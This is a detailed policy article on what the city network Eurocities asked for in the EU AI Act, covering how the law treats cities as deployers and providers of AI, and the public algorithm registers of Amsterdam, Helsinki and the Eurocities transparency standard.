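# Eurocities and the EU AI Act: what cities asked for on public-sector AI, and what the law requires

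## Eurocities and the AI Act

Eurocities is a network of large European cities that represents its members before European Union institutions. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sets rules for bodies that develop or use AI systems, and a city government can do either. The European Commission proposed the Act on 21 April 2021. Eurocities published its first reaction a day later and went into more detail that December, while the European Parliament and the member states were still working on the text.

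### The network and its positions

Eurocities was founded in 1986 and has over 200 large cities as members, in 38 countries and with more than 150 million inhabitants in total. Some members are outside the EU, such as Glasgow, which is listed beside social affairs on the organisation chart that Eurocities (2024) issued in January 2024. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces the current wording of Article 2, under which the Act covers a body that uses AI outside the Union only if someone in the Union uses the system's output. Eurocities' positions therefore come from a somewhat wider group of cities than the Act binds.

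Eurocities divides its work by theme. Its 2024 organisation chart shows an executive committee, a Brussels office and six forums, which cover culture, economic development, the environment, digital matters, mobility and social affairs. Some 40 working groups deal with narrower subjects such as noise. In these forums and groups, member cities agree on what Eurocities calls "common positions", and the network bases its advocacy in Brussels on them.

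Eurocities' work on AI is handled by its Digital Forum. In 2021 the forum was called the Knowledge Society Forum and was chaired by Barcelona. It still had that name on a chart issued in May 2023 (Eurocities, 2023), but had become the Digital Forum by January 2024. The forum meets yearly, most recently in Sofia in April 2026, so that cities can compare their practice and, according to Eurocities' *How European cities are making AI work for people* (2026), strengthen their advocacy towards the EU institutions. Now that the Act is law, part of the forum's work is helping members apply it. Helsinki alone runs between 30 and 50 AI projects a year, many of them in the Act's high-risk class, according to Eurocities' *Building a common digital culture for cities* (2026).

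### Living-in.EU

Much of what Eurocities said about the proposal comes from a meeting of a second, looser alliance. According to Eurocities' *Living-in.EU*, Eurocities started that alliance in 2019 with two other networks, Open & Agile Smart Cities and the European Network of Living Labs. The Commission, the Finnish presidency of the EU and the Committee of the Regions (the EU's assembly of local and regional politicians) supported it. Its founding text is a political declaration on the digital transformation of cities and communities, which over 60 EU, national, regional and city leaders had signed by January 2020.

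Living-in.EU tells newcomers in its one-page introduction that signing brings no obligations. Its signatories include regions and countries as well as cities, and companies and universities can join as supporters. Eurocities therefore does not necessarily share the alliance's views, even though it has run the secretariat.

It did so through Go Li.EU, a four-year project that began in October 2022, funded by the EU's Digital Europe programme. Living-in.EU's *The Go Li.EU Project* lists the three founders, the Council of European Municipalities and Regions, and the regional research network ERRIN as the five partner networks. By the time the project ended on 30 September 2026, the alliance had 222 signatories and 248 supporters. Living-in.EU has since stopped its working groups and will close its online platform on 14 December 2026. In April, Living-in.EU (2026) told members that Eurocities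 and its partners were looking for further funding.

### The four levels of risk

The Act sorts uses of AI into four levels of risk, with stricter duties at higher levels. The highest level covers practices that the Act bans outright. The European Commission currently counts nine, including social scoring. A city would break the law if it rated residents' trustworthiness from their general behaviour and then cut low scorers off from unrelated services.

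The Act's high-risk level, below the bans, covers systems that are allowed only under strict requirements. One example is software that a city buys to analyse data on applicants for social assistance and recommend whether to pay them. The requirements are strict because a biased or mistaken recommendation could deprive a household of its income. The training data must be of high quality, the system must log its activity, a human must be able to oversee it, and the documentation must let the authorities judge whether it complies.

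High-risk uses of this sort appear in Annex III, a list of areas that also covers education, employment and critical infrastructure. Whether a system is listed depends on what it does, and many municipal AI systems fall outside the list. According to Eurocities' *Cities discuss regulation of AI and its many challenges* (2022), Yordanka Ivanova, a legal and policy officer at the Commission, told cities in December 2021 that the proposal did not regulate every public service that uses AI, but did regulate systems that assess people's eligibility for social assistance and benefits. In *Risk levels*, the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur likewise places decisions on welfare benefits among the uses that the final law strictly regulates.

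At the third level, the main duty is openness. Eurocities' *Cities lead the way in building Europe's AI future* (2025) describes a prototype assistant, built by Munich, that lets people query the city's map and geodata portal in ordinary language. People who use a chatbot like this should know that they are dealing with a machine. The lowest level has no specific rules and includes most AI systems in use in the EU. A city's email spam filter is a typical example.

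A system can fall into two risk categories at once. In slides included in Noordzij's *The impact of the Artificial Intelligence Act proposal on European cities* (2021), the Commission notes that the categories are "not mutually exclusive". If a chatbot like Munich's also assessed benefit claims, it would have to meet the high-risk requirements and tell people that it was a machine.

### Provider and deployer

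The level of risk determines how strict the rules are. Which rules a body must follow depends on whether it is a provider or a deployer, as defined in Article 3 of the Act. A *provider* is a person, company, public authority or other body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and then markets it or puts it into service under its own name or trademark. It makes no difference whether the body charges for the system. A *deployer* is a body "using an AI system under its authority", except where the use is personal and non-professional. The 2021 proposal called the deployer the "user", as do the documents from that year.

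The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence*, a set of questions and answers on the Act, uses recruitment software to illustrate the terms "provider" and "deployer". The firm that develops a CV-screening tool is the provider, and a bank that buys the tool is a deployer. In the social assistance case, the software company is likewise the provider, and the city is the deployer because its welfare office uses the system under the city's authority. The Act has a separate term for the applicants, "affected persons".

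A city that finds no suitable product on the market may pay a firm to build an AI system and run it under the city's own name. The city is then the provider as well as the deployer, even if it wrote none of the code, because it had the system developed and "putting into service" includes supply for a body's own use.

Under the 2021 proposal, the provider of a high-risk system had to draw up the technical documentation, put the system through a conformity assessment (the procedure for showing that it meets the requirements) and register it in an EU database. The user had fewer duties, chiefly to follow the instructions, oversee the system, keep its logs and report serious incidents. A city that buys a system takes on the user's duties, and one that commissions its own may take on the provider's as well.

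### From White Paper to law

The Act took about four and a half years from first outline to entry into force. The Commission began with a White Paper, which set out options for discussion before there was a bill. After the formal proposal, the Parliament and the Council of the EU, where the member states' governments sit, each settled on a position. Negotiators from the two institutions then worked out a common text with the Commission in closed negotiations known as a trilogue. Most of the dates below come from the Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act*, and the figures for the Parliament's vote come from Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position*.

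| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| February 2020 | The Commission publishes its White Paper on AI |
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act |
| 6 December 2022 | The Council adopts its position |
| 14 June 2023 | The Parliament adopts its position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions; the trilogue opens that evening |
| 9 December 2023 | Negotiators reach a political deal after three days of talks |
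| 21 May 2024 | The Council formally adopts the Act |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |

The text kept changing between these dates. On 29 November 2021, for example, the Slovenian presidency of the Council proposed a compromise that altered the passages on social scoring, biometric recognition and high-risk uses. Eurocities presented its most detailed comments on the proposal two and a half weeks later.

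The Act's duties apply in stages after its entry into force. The first bans took effect in February 2025, and the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) delayed the high-risk rules for Annex III until 2 December 2027. Until then, neither the city with the social assistance software nor its supplier has to meet them.

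### What Eurocities put on record

Most of Eurocities' known statements about the law are in four documents, the earliest of which predates the bill. Eurocities' *People-centred artificial intelligence in cities* (14 April 2020) responded to a Commission package that contained the White Paper and a European data strategy. Two of the paper's five recommendations are peripheral to this subject. They called for the coming Data Act to secure public bodies' access to data held by businesses, and for the EU to spend more on skills, digital literacy and gender equality.

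The other three concern AI regulation directly. Eurocities wanted a central EU body or agency to develop procedures for verifying and validating AI and to guarantee security and public safety. It also wanted a task force of AI experts and local administration experts to define high-risk uses better. People who know how a benefits office works would then have helped decide whether benefits software counted as high-risk. Finally, it wanted the future rules to take account of the principles of Cities for Digital Rights, a coalition of cities. The Act had no articles yet, so these requests don't show what Eurocities thought of any particular one. Living-in.EU's *The impact of the Artificial Intelligence Act proposal on European cities* (2021), the announcement of a webinar held twenty months after the response, cites the response on how cities use algorithms to predict demand for services.

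Eurocities published the news article *First AI regulation* on 22 April 2021, the day after the AI Act was proposed. It mostly quotes Laia Bonet, deputy mayor of Barcelona and then chair of the Knowledge Society Forum, and Touria Meliani, deputy mayor of Amsterdam. The article welcomes the proposal and calls for local governments to have a role in the planned European AI Board. Bonet criticises the proposal as too lenient on biometric surveillance and on companies that check their own products, while Meliani discusses AI that serves society and Amsterdam's Civic AI Lab. The article attributes some of these demands to "cities", but the call for a Europe-wide ban on biometric recognition is in Bonet's own words. Because Bonet held both a city office and a network office, it is unclear how far the other members had agreed to that wording.

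The slides of 16 December 2021, from the webinar just mentioned, are a more reliable source. Living-in.EU's legal and ethics subgroup held the webinar for its signatories. Federica Bordelot, a policy adviser at Eurocities, spoke under the heading "Eurocities messages" and covered the definition of AI, the duties of users, data protection, the high-risk list, technical standards and the AI Board. The City of Stockholm's eight concerns are on a separate slide. Noordzij's slides are therefore the best guide to what Eurocities asked for as a network, although the bullet points give little of the reasoning and don't show which demands mattered most. Ivanova spoke for the Commission at the same event, so Eurocities put its case directly to the institution that had written the proposal, though the power to amend it now lay with the Parliament and the Council.

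The Eurocities article of 3 January 2022 reports on that same webinar, so it and the slides corroborate each other only weakly where they agree. The article adds spoken remarks, including Bordelot's complaint that the private sector still had too much influence over the requirements for AI systems. It is less precise about who said what. For example, it includes the question of who decides whether a system counts as high-risk without attributing it to anyone, while the slides attribute it to Stockholm. Living-in.EU's *Developing Synergies towards an urban-fair AI ACT*, a third and shorter account, mentions five risk levels where the Commission's slides show four.

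The January article dates the end of the public consultation on the proposal to August 2021 but mentions no formal submission from Eurocities. There is less evidence for the following two years, and little on Eurocities' views on the trilogue. In January 2023, five months before those talks began, nine cities working through the network published a shared format for public registers of algorithms, which Eurocities' *Nine cities set standards for the transparent use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) announced. The network's next general statement on digital policy, *A people-centred digital transformation starts in cities* (2024), dates from June 2024, after the Council had adopted the Act.

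## Cities as users of AI: duties, safeguards and a say in oversight

Private companies design the vast majority of the AI systems that local and regional authorities use, according to the European Committee of the Regions' *European approach to artificial intelligence* (2021). Under the 2021 proposal for the AI Act, a city was therefore usually a user rather than a provider. That December, Eurocities complained that the proposal concentrated on providers and left unclear what it meant for local governments, which are mainly users.

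### An unclear role

Eurocities wanted the law to specify which requirements applied to providers, which to users and which to both. Stockholm similarly wanted to know, in the first of its eight concerns, which requirements were mandatory for which authorities, organisations and companies. It also asked for further risk analyses of the law's consequences for the public sector.

An overview that the Commission showed at the same webinar, included in Noordzij's slides, assigns eight duties to providers and five to users. The fifth user duty is only a reminder that existing laws still apply, including the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Ivanova told the cities that public authorities' main obligations would come with the high-risk uses named in the proposal. Cities could tell from this when they would have duties, but it was harder to tell which ones. The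 networks' reports mixed up the duties of providers and users. Both the article by Eurocities and the shorter account by Living-in.EU list a quality management system among the requirements for public authorities, but the Commission's overview assigns that duty only to providers.

The Committee of the Regions had adopted its opinion two weeks before the webinar. It regretted that the proposal did not refer to local and regional authorities, although the law would apply to public as well as private bodies. The Committee asked for clearer definitions of "provider" and "user", particularly for living labs, where companies, researchers, public authorities and residents develop and test a system together. It was also worried about the administrative burden. A study supported by the Commission had estimated that certifying one AI system could cost €16,800 to €23,000 on average, roughly 10 to 14%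 of the development costs.

The final Act mentions local public authorities mostly as bodies that may need help. Article 62 requires member states to provide training and advice channels for smaller companies, deployers and, "as appropriate", local public authorities.

### From "user" to "deployer"

The Council's position of December 2022 still used the term "user". The Parliament replaced it with "deployer" in its position of June 2023, and the trilogue kept the new word. The definition hardly changed. "Deployer" points more clearly to the city that runs a chatbot, since "user" could also suggest the resident who types a question into it. In its 2021 statements, Eurocities asked for clarity about the role but did not propose the new word, so there is no basis for crediting the network with the change.

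The duties changed more than the definition did. Article 26 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, sets out what a deployer of a high-risk system must do. A welfare office that assesses applications for social assistance with software it has bought must follow the supplier's instructions and assign oversight to staff with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the city controls the input data, it must ensure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. It must monitor the system and keep the logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or rights, it must stop using it and alert the supplier and the authorities. As a public body, it must also register its use in the EU database.

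The city must tell applicants when it uses a high-risk system in decisions about them. The 2021 proposal did not require users to do this, and the Committee of the Regions had asked for people affected by such systems to be told. Under Article 86, an applicant significantly affected by a decision can also ask the city to explain the system's role in it.

The Act leaves cities some room in how they organise human oversight. In Riga, AI helps prepare evidence for traffic penalties and a police inspector makes the final decision, according to Eurocities. A city can also decide not to use a system at all. The Hague rejected AI for classifying job applicants because it considered the risk of bias too high.

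### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 adds a duty that the 2021 proposal did not contain. Before a public body first uses a high-risk system from Annex III, it must assess in writing how the system could affect people's rights. The only exception is for systems used in critical infrastructure. The assessment must cover:

- the process in which the body will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
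- which groups of people the system is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to them
- how staff will oversee the system
- what the body will do if a risk materialises, including how people can complain

The body sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that checks compliance. The body can rely on an earlier assessment of a similar case. If it has already covered some of these points in a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR, the new assessment supplements that one.

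The Parliament's position of June 2023 would have required an assessment from nearly all deployers of high-risk systems. The final Act limits the duty to public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and deployers of certain credit-scoring and insurance systems. Smart City Dialog (2024), a German platform on smart cities, notes that the Act treats the public and private sectors alike with a few exceptions. The assessment duty is one of these exceptions, and it creates more work for a city than for most companies that use the same recruitment software.

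The Committee of the Regions had proposed something similar in 2021. Its amendment would have required users of high-risk systems to make an ethical assessment beforehand, explain which values they had weighed against each other, and keep assessing the system's actual impact throughout its life. Eurocities' part of the webinar slides contains no such request.

### When a city becomes a provider

Public authorities will be deployers in most cases, according to Living-in.EU's *AI Act*, a summary of a webinar held in mid-2024. Article 25 describes three ways in which a deployer can nevertheless become the provider of a high-risk system:

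- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service.
- It substantially modifies such a system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

A city would do the last of these if it bought a general chatbot to answer residents' questions and then used it to assess benefit claims. It would then take on a provider's duties, including the conformity assessment. The original supplier would have to cooperate and hand over the necessary information, unless it had clearly stated that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system. The 2021 proposal already contained a similar rule, so this part of a city's position was clearer than the rest.

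Joint development remains difficult. In *EU Regulation and Use of AI in the Municipal Sector*, a position paper for the Association of Finnish Cities and Municipalities, Jormanainen (2025) asks when a "user" that develops a system with a partner takes on the obligations of a "provider". The Committee of the Regions had raised nearly the same question about living labs four years earlier. The Finnish paper still uses the word "user", which the Act had replaced more than a year before.

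The paper also makes the stronger claim that EU rules have halted the development of high-risk applications in particular. Finnish municipalities often avoid these projects, and those in the "grey area" around them, because of the legal risks and paperwork. The paper names no abandoned projects and gives no count of them. The high-risk duties did not yet apply in October 2025, so any effect came from municipalities' expectations about them.

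The Finnish association proposes letting a municipality ask the national authorities, before making a major investment, for a binding decision on whether a planned system is lawful under the AI Act and the GDPR. In 2021 the Committee of the Regions had called for an authority to give substantial advice in advance, but did not ask for it to be binding.

### The definition of AI and the high-risk list

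Eurocities' other demands concerned the content of the law and who would supervise it. Local governments generally favoured a broad definition of AI because they wanted the regulation to be complete and effective. The proposal covered software built with any of the techniques listed in an annex, including machine learning, logic-based methods and statistical approaches. The Committee of the Regions wanted that list to be open-ended.

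The final Act has no list of techniques and instead defines an AI system by its ability to infer from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. Its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. A benefits calculator that applies a fixed formula may therefore fall outside the Act, although the broader 2021 wording, which was closer to what Eurocities wanted, might have covered it.

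Eurocities considered the list in Annex III too short and offered to help add uses in biometric identification, education and migration, as well as new areas such as healthcare. The final list adds uses in several of these areas, including emotion recognition, software that monitors students for cheating in tests, and systems that sort emergency patients by urgency. Healthcare did not become an area of its own. Other bodies also lobbied for a longer list, and there is no evidence that any of these additions came from Eurocities.

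The Committee of the Regions wanted to narrow the rule on benefits. The proposal covered systems that "evaluate" eligibility for public assistance, and the Committee wanted to change this to "evaluate and decide on" because it saw little risk in analysis alone. The high-risk rules might then not have covered software that only recommended whether to pay an applicant. The final text kept "evaluate" without the addition.

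Eurocities supported the mechanism that lets the Commission update Annex III, the list of high-risk uses, and asked why there was no similar mechanism for banned and limited-risk uses. Under the final Act, the Commission reviews the list of bans every year, but changing it requires new legislation.

Stockholm asked who would decide whether a system was high-risk. Under the final Act, the provider decides first. If a system falls within an Annex III area but the provider concludes that it poses no significant risk, the provider can document its reasons and treat the system as not high-risk, unless the system profiles people. The meaning of "profiling", which the Finnish municipalities find unclear, therefore matters a great deal to them.

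### Biometric identification

Eurocities softened its public position on biometric identification between April and December 2021, moving to a ban that would cover fewer systems and could end. In an April article published by Eurocities, Bonet called for an outright ban on biometric recognition systems across Europe and said that the evidence of threats to human rights justified making it indefinite. In its December slides, Eurocities called for an outright ban on mass biometric identification in public spaces "until respect of fundamental rights is verified". Bordelot added at the webinar that the systems would have to be compatible with the GDPR.

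Both versions went further than the proposal, which banned only real-time identification by law enforcement in publicly accessible spaces. The proposal still let police use it there to search for victims of crime, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects of certain offences punishable by at least three years in prison.

The final Act keeps this structure but tightens the conditions. It limits the search for suspects to listed offences with a maximum sentence of at least four years. Police need prior authorisation from a court or an independent authority, except in urgent cases, and member states can ban such use. Identifying people later from recorded footage is legal but classed as high-risk. Neither Bonet's ban nor the conditional one became law.

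The Committee of the Regions, which did not ask for a full ban, wanted police to consult the local authorities concerned before using real-time identification, or to inform them immediately in urgent cases, because those authorities manage public spaces. The Act requires neither.

Eurocities also asked for guidance on how AI systems outside the high-risk class should process personal data, which the proposal barely covered. The Act leaves the GDPR in force, so a city may have to apply both laws to the same system.

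### Checks on suppliers and technical standards

Bonet said in April 2021 that conformity "cannot be left in the hands of private companies". According to the article, cities wanted the EU to pay for independent mechanisms to check all AI providers. Eurocities repeated the complaint in December, saying that most conformity assessment for high-risk systems relied on the developers themselves.

This demand failed almost entirely. Under Article 43, providers check their own high-risk systems in every Annex III area except biometrics. Providers of biometric systems must involve an outside body if they have not fully applied the relevant standards. The supplier of the social assistance software can therefore declare that its own product complies. Under the same rule, a city that is itself the provider also avoids the cost of an outside assessment.

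The European Committee of the Regions had asked providers to publish a summary of each conformity assessment so that the public could check it. Its opinion of December 2025 went further, calling for a European certification system for AI tools in public administrations (European Committee of the Regions, 2026). It also wanted public contracts to guarantee a right to independent audits.

If a provider follows the EU's official technical standards, its AI system is presumed to comply with the Act. Eurocities wanted these standards to start from citizens' needs and local authorities to be a key player in the European standards organisations. This position reflected Bordelot's complaint about private-sector influence. The Committee of the Regions had a more practical reason: the way companies and assessment bodies interpret the rules when they check a system affects how local authorities can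 work with it. Article 40 of the final Act calls for balanced representation in standard-setting but gives cities no specific role.

### The AI Board and the advisory forum

Eurocities welcomed the planned AI Board and wanted local governments to have a formal voice in it, as "official stakeholders for consultation". It argued that cities try out AI early, so they can quickly notice risks to safety and rights. They also have direct contact with universities and companies, and platforms through which residents can take part. The network asked for a clear division of work between the new Board and the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national privacy regulators.

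The Committee of the Regions proposed letting the Board invite regional and local authorities to meetings that concerned them. It also wanted member states to be able to give those authorities supervisory tasks.

The EU AI Board has no seat for cities. It consists of one representative from each member state, according to Akin Gump's *EU Commission Host First High-Level Meeting of the New EU AI Board*, and the European Data Protection Supervisor attends as an observer. At the meeting on 10 September 2024, Finland's delegation came from its finance ministry and Denmark's from its Agency for Digital Government, according to the European Commission's *Attendance List* (2024). The Board can invite other national authorities or experts case by case, but the Act does not mention inviting local authorities.

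At the December 2021 webinar, Ivanova had also raised the possibility of an expert group in which cities and public authorities would be represented. The proposal did not provide for one, but the Commission said it intended to create it. The final Act has an advisory forum for the Board and the Commission. The European Commission's *Article 67* lists industry, start-ups, small businesses, civil society and academia among the forum's members, but not local government.

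The European Commission chose 174 members for the forum from more than 700 applicants. The five permanent members are the EU's agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity and the three European standards organisations, so none is a city body. It is unclear whether a city network has one of the other places, because the Commission's overview does not name the appointed members or the forum's one current observer.

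The forum also started late. *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026), by ECNL, a civil society organisation with a member in the forum, dates the forum's creation to June 2026, nine months after applications closed. By then the Commission had done much of its work on the high-risk guidelines and the Digital Omnibus on AI without the forum's advice. ECNL counts 36 registered non-profits among the members.

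### Guidance, money and legal certainty

Since the Act became law, cities have mostly asked for help in applying it. The Committee of the Regions welcomed the Act in its November 2024 opinion, *Challenges and opportunities of artificial intelligence in the public sector*, but warned that Europe's approach would be incomplete without guidelines for regional and local governments. It also feared an "AI gap" between administrations that could master the technology and those that could not.

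In May 2025 Living-in.EU held a webinar on the Commission's planned Apply AI Strategy, which aims to increase the use of AI in industry and the public sector. Helsinki described the legal uncertainty that cities face under the AI Act. According to Living-in.EU's *Implementing AI in public administrations*, the participating cities and regions ranked complex regulation among the biggest barriers to using AI and also cited a lack of data. Their comments contributed to a joint response to the Commission's consultation.

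Living-in.EU and Eurocities drew on that response when the Committee of the Regions consulted them later in 2025. They asked for practical guidance on the AI Act and related rules on data, privacy and cybersecurity. They also wanted more money to expand AI projects, resources to train staff, and clarity about regulatory sandboxes, in which developers can test AI under an authority's supervision. Living-in.EU's *The Committee of the Regions has adopted its opinion* says the Committee's December opinion reflected key aspects of their input, and quotes the opinion's call for a single AI fund for regional and local authorities. This source is rare in connecting Eurocities' lobbying with a resulting text, although the Committee's opinions are only advisory.

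The European Committee of the Regions also wanted the AI Act Service Desks, which answer questions about the law, to treat local administrations as a priority group and to work in all EU languages. It cited a study in which 86% of local and regional representatives described their use of AI as unsystematic, partial or limited to pilots. In May 2026 the Committee repeated its call for a fund and asked for standard templates and model contracts, according to its *Regions and cities call for clearer EU digital rules*.

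Much of the promised help was late. The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines on high-risk systems by 2 February 2026, but the Commission was still collecting comments on a draft until 23 June, as CMS's *EU Commission opens public discusson on draft guidelines* reports. In April, Living-in.EU's *Legal WG webinar* (2026) criticised repeated delays and said that existing support such as the Service Desk often did not suit public authorities. It also said that the proposal to postpone the high-risk duties made it harder for cities to plan. Cities wanted legal certainty to protect themselves from liability and to keep residents' trust. Amsterdam and Helsinki presented tools they already used to work out whether a planned system was high-risk, and other cities had begun to carry out fundamental rights impact assessments or keep algorithm registers before the Act required them to.

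## Public registers of the algorithms that cities use

An algorithm register is a public list of the algorithms that a city or other public body uses, with an explanation of how it uses them. Amsterdam and Helsinki together launched what were probably the world's first registers in September 2020, seven months before the Commission proposed the AI Act. Eurocities later used them as the basis for a common format that any city could adopt.

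### The Amsterdam and Helsinki registers

Both registers started with only a few systems. According to Wray's *Helsinki and Amsterdam launch AI registers to detail city systems* (2020), Helsinki first listed a system for managing library stock and several chatbots, which recommended books or answered questions about pregnancy, health and parking. Amsterdam listed software for parking control, software that sorted residents' reports of problems in public spaces, and an algorithm that ranked reports of possible illegal holiday rentals. The entries described each system's data, risks and human oversight, and readers could send feedback. Saidot, a Finnish company, built both registers.

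Amsterdam called its register a beta version and said it would eventually include all the city's algorithms. According to The Next Web's *Amsterdam and Helsinki become first cities to launch AI registers*, both registers needed much more detail before they could improve public understanding.

Helsinki and Amsterdam justified the registers by residents' right to know and by the need for trust. The City of Helsinki's *Get to know AI Register* states that everyone should have understandable, up-to-date information about how algorithms affect their lives, and Amsterdam makes the same argument in almost the same words. In Eurocities' *How does your city use and manage your digital data?* (2023), Helsinki official Pasi Rautio said that Finns generally trust the public sector, but that the city could lose that trust if it was not open about using technologies that some people fear.

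According to the Cities Coalition for Digital Rights' *9 European cities set a common data algorithm register standard*, registers are a way to document the decisions and assumptions behind each system, which helps local governments manage their AI as well as explain it.

### The Algorithmic Transparency Standard

On 19 January 2023 the Eurocities Digital Forum Lab, which develops digital tools for cities to share, published the Algorithmic Transparency Standard. Barcelona, Bologna, the Brussels Capital Region, Eindhoven, Mannheim, Rotterdam and Sofia had worked on it for about six months, building on the registers of Amsterdam and Helsinki, the only models Eurocities names. AOC, a Catalan public body for digital administration, says the standard is based on the British one.

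The Commission had encouraged this work, promising in its revised Coordinated Plan on AI of 2021 to support public administrations, including cities, in creating algorithm registers. *Webinar on AI Procurement*, a set of Commission slides (Ní Earcáin, 2022), lists the Eurocities Digital Forum beside a project to develop common requirements for such registers. Cities were therefore working on voluntary registers with the Commission's support while the Parliament and the Council were still negotiating the Act.

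The core of the standard is a data schema, a template that sets out which fields a register entry should have and what type of information goes into each. Eurocities describes these as the "minimum required fields for a common baseline" in its slides, *Algorithm transparency standard* (2023). The participating cities agreed on the goals of a register, then worked out which functions it needed and what information those functions required. They tested the resulting template locally. Other cities can download it for free as a spreadsheet or a machine-readable file and follow a seven-step guide.

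A shared template lets people compare algorithms within a city and between cities, as CIDOB's *Algorithmic Transparency Standard* points out. It also saves other cities from having to design their own. But Lodewijk Noordzij of Eurocities said in Wray's *Standard launched to help cities open up about algorithms* (2023) that agreeing on what to disclose was "only the first step". A city still has to decide which algorithms to register first, keep the entries up to date and draft suitable contracts with suppliers.

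### The holiday-rental entry

The schema has six groups of fields. Amsterdam's holiday-rental algorithm, one of the first systems the city registered, shows what they can contain. Its entry is now in the Dutch government's national Algorithm Register, under the title *Enforcing illegal holiday rentals*. That register has its own format, but most of the information fits into the Eurocities groups.

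| Group | Examples of fields | Amsterdam's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Basic information | Name, description, responsible organisation, contact | "Enforcing illegal holiday rentals"; Municipality of Amsterdam; an email address |
| Use case | Decision-making process, goals, impact, risks, risk category | Ranks reports so that staff can investigate the most likely violations first; "impactful" algorithm |
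| Data | Source data, training data, bias, data protection impact assessment | Population and building records, and cases from the past five years; no statement on bias; impact assessment field empty |
| Algorithm | Type, methods, alternatives considered | A random forest, which averages the results of many decision trees; no alternatives named |
| Oversight | Performance monitoring, human intervention, objection procedure | Staff investigate and decide; one person monitors the algorithm; no objection procedure |
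| Metadata | Information about the entry itself | Last changed on 10 September 2025 |

People in Amsterdam may rent out their homes to tourists for up to 30 nights a year, to no more than four people at a time, and must notify the city. When a neighbour or a rental platform reported a suspected violation, the algorithm used patterns in earlier cases to estimate how likely the rental was to be illegal. A method called SHAP then showed staff which factors had raised or lowered the estimate. Staff researched the address, visited it and discussed the file before anyone made a decision.

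The entry lists occupants' names and dates of birth among the data used, and the city acknowledges that the algorithm substantially influences the order in which staff handle reports. But the entry doesn't show how often the estimates were right, or whether the ranking sent inspectors to some groups of residents more often than to others.

Amsterdam first put the algorithm on the register nearly two years before its official start date of July 2022, and the entry remains now that the algorithm is out of use. This follows the Eurocities standard's recommendation to document an algorithm from development until the city dismantles it.

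### A voluntary model

The standard is voluntary. Cities can also use it to register systems that are not high-risk, such as spam filters, because the risk category is only one of the fields to fill in. Eurocities noted at the launch that most cities mainly use simple algorithms.

The standard was partly a preparation for the AI Act. Wray's 2023 article lists changes in legislation, advances in technology and residents' expectations as reasons why cities needed to prepare, then describes the Act's planned public database. Eurocities did not mention the Act in its press release, and presented the standard as a way to prevent future misuse of data and to give other cities a model they could use straight away.

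None of Eurocities' known statements asks the EU to make such registers compulsory. The closest thing to a demand came from Paula Boet Serrano, who managed digital rights projects for Barcelona. In Eurocities' article on the launch, Boet Serrano pointed out that the cities' work was entirely voluntary and suggested that a law requiring all public bodies to disclose their use of AI might be a logical next step. Eurocities does not seem to have taken up the suggestion. Its June 2024 statement on digital policy listed the schema as part of cities' existing work. The statement's requests to the EU included a governance framework for digital rights, but not a duty to keep registers.

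Civil society groups did ask for a legal duty to register AI systems. In July 2023, early in the trilogue, 150 organisations supported Access Now's *Civil society statement on fundamental rights in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, which 13 groups had drafted, including Amnesty International and AlgorithmWatch. The organisations wanted every use of a high-risk system, and every use of any AI system in the public sphere, to be registered in the EU database before it began. Helsinki, for example, would have had to register a library chatbot before switching it on. The organisations also opposed any exemption for high-risk systems in policing and migration control.

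Both the groups and Eurocities wanted the public to know about more than the high-risk systems, but Eurocities left each city to decide whether and when to register a system. The final Act requires cities to register a use only if it is high-risk.

### Do registers show the systems that matter?

Academics soon disagreed about the first two registers. In a 2020 editorial, *Artificial Intelligence as a Public Service*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi called them a positive step from which others could learn. Corinne Cath and Fieke Jansen replied in *Dutch Comfort* (2021) that the registers listed a small number of mostly harmless systems and left out the contested ones. A city could then look open while the public learned little about the algorithms most likely to hurt people, such as those used in welfare.

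This criticism still fits Helsinki fairly well. The city's register, *Artificial intelligence systems of Helsinki*, had nine entries in September 2026: eight chatbots, one of them no longer in use, and the library stock system. The city listed the same kinds of system in 2020. Yet Helsinki runs 30 to 50 AI projects a year, according to Eurocities. Some of these may never have reached the public, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the gap is large. Rautio admitted in 2023 that the city, with almost 40,000 employees, did not know whether it had registered all its algorithms.

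Amsterdam's list now includes more algorithms that could harm residents. The Algorithm Register's page *Municipality of Amsterdam* lists "Smart check", a tool that helped staff decide which applications for social assistance to investigate, and a model for detecting illegal subletting of social housing, though the city no longer uses either. The systems still in use include facial comparison software, meant to catch people who register with a lookalike's identity document, and an application form that can automatically award a benefit to self-employed people. The list also has many uncontroversial entries, such as software that locates lampposts.

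The entries vary in quality. Amsterdam names three impact assessments for "Smart check" but leaves that field empty for the facial comparison software, even though it classes both as "impactful". As long as registration is voluntary, residents cannot tell from the register alone whether the city has left anything out, even if the list grows longer.

Barcelona, by contrast, planned to start its register with the algorithms that had the greatest impact, and to consider how residents saw them as well as how they worked. Boet Serrano gave the example of a language-processing tool that supports social workers. The city considered the tool's actual impact low because it did not interact directly with residents, but wanted to publish information about it because people might reasonably worry about AI in social services.

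Registers can also be incomplete for practical reasons. Cities told Wray about the staff time involved, disagreements over what counts as an algorithm, and confidentiality clauses in suppliers' contracts. Algorithms are also hard to find when many departments buy their own software. Helsinki responded by setting up specialist teams, so that colleagues who start an AI project are more likely to involve someone who knows about the register. Rotterdam created an external advisory board in August 2022 to examine its use of algorithms.

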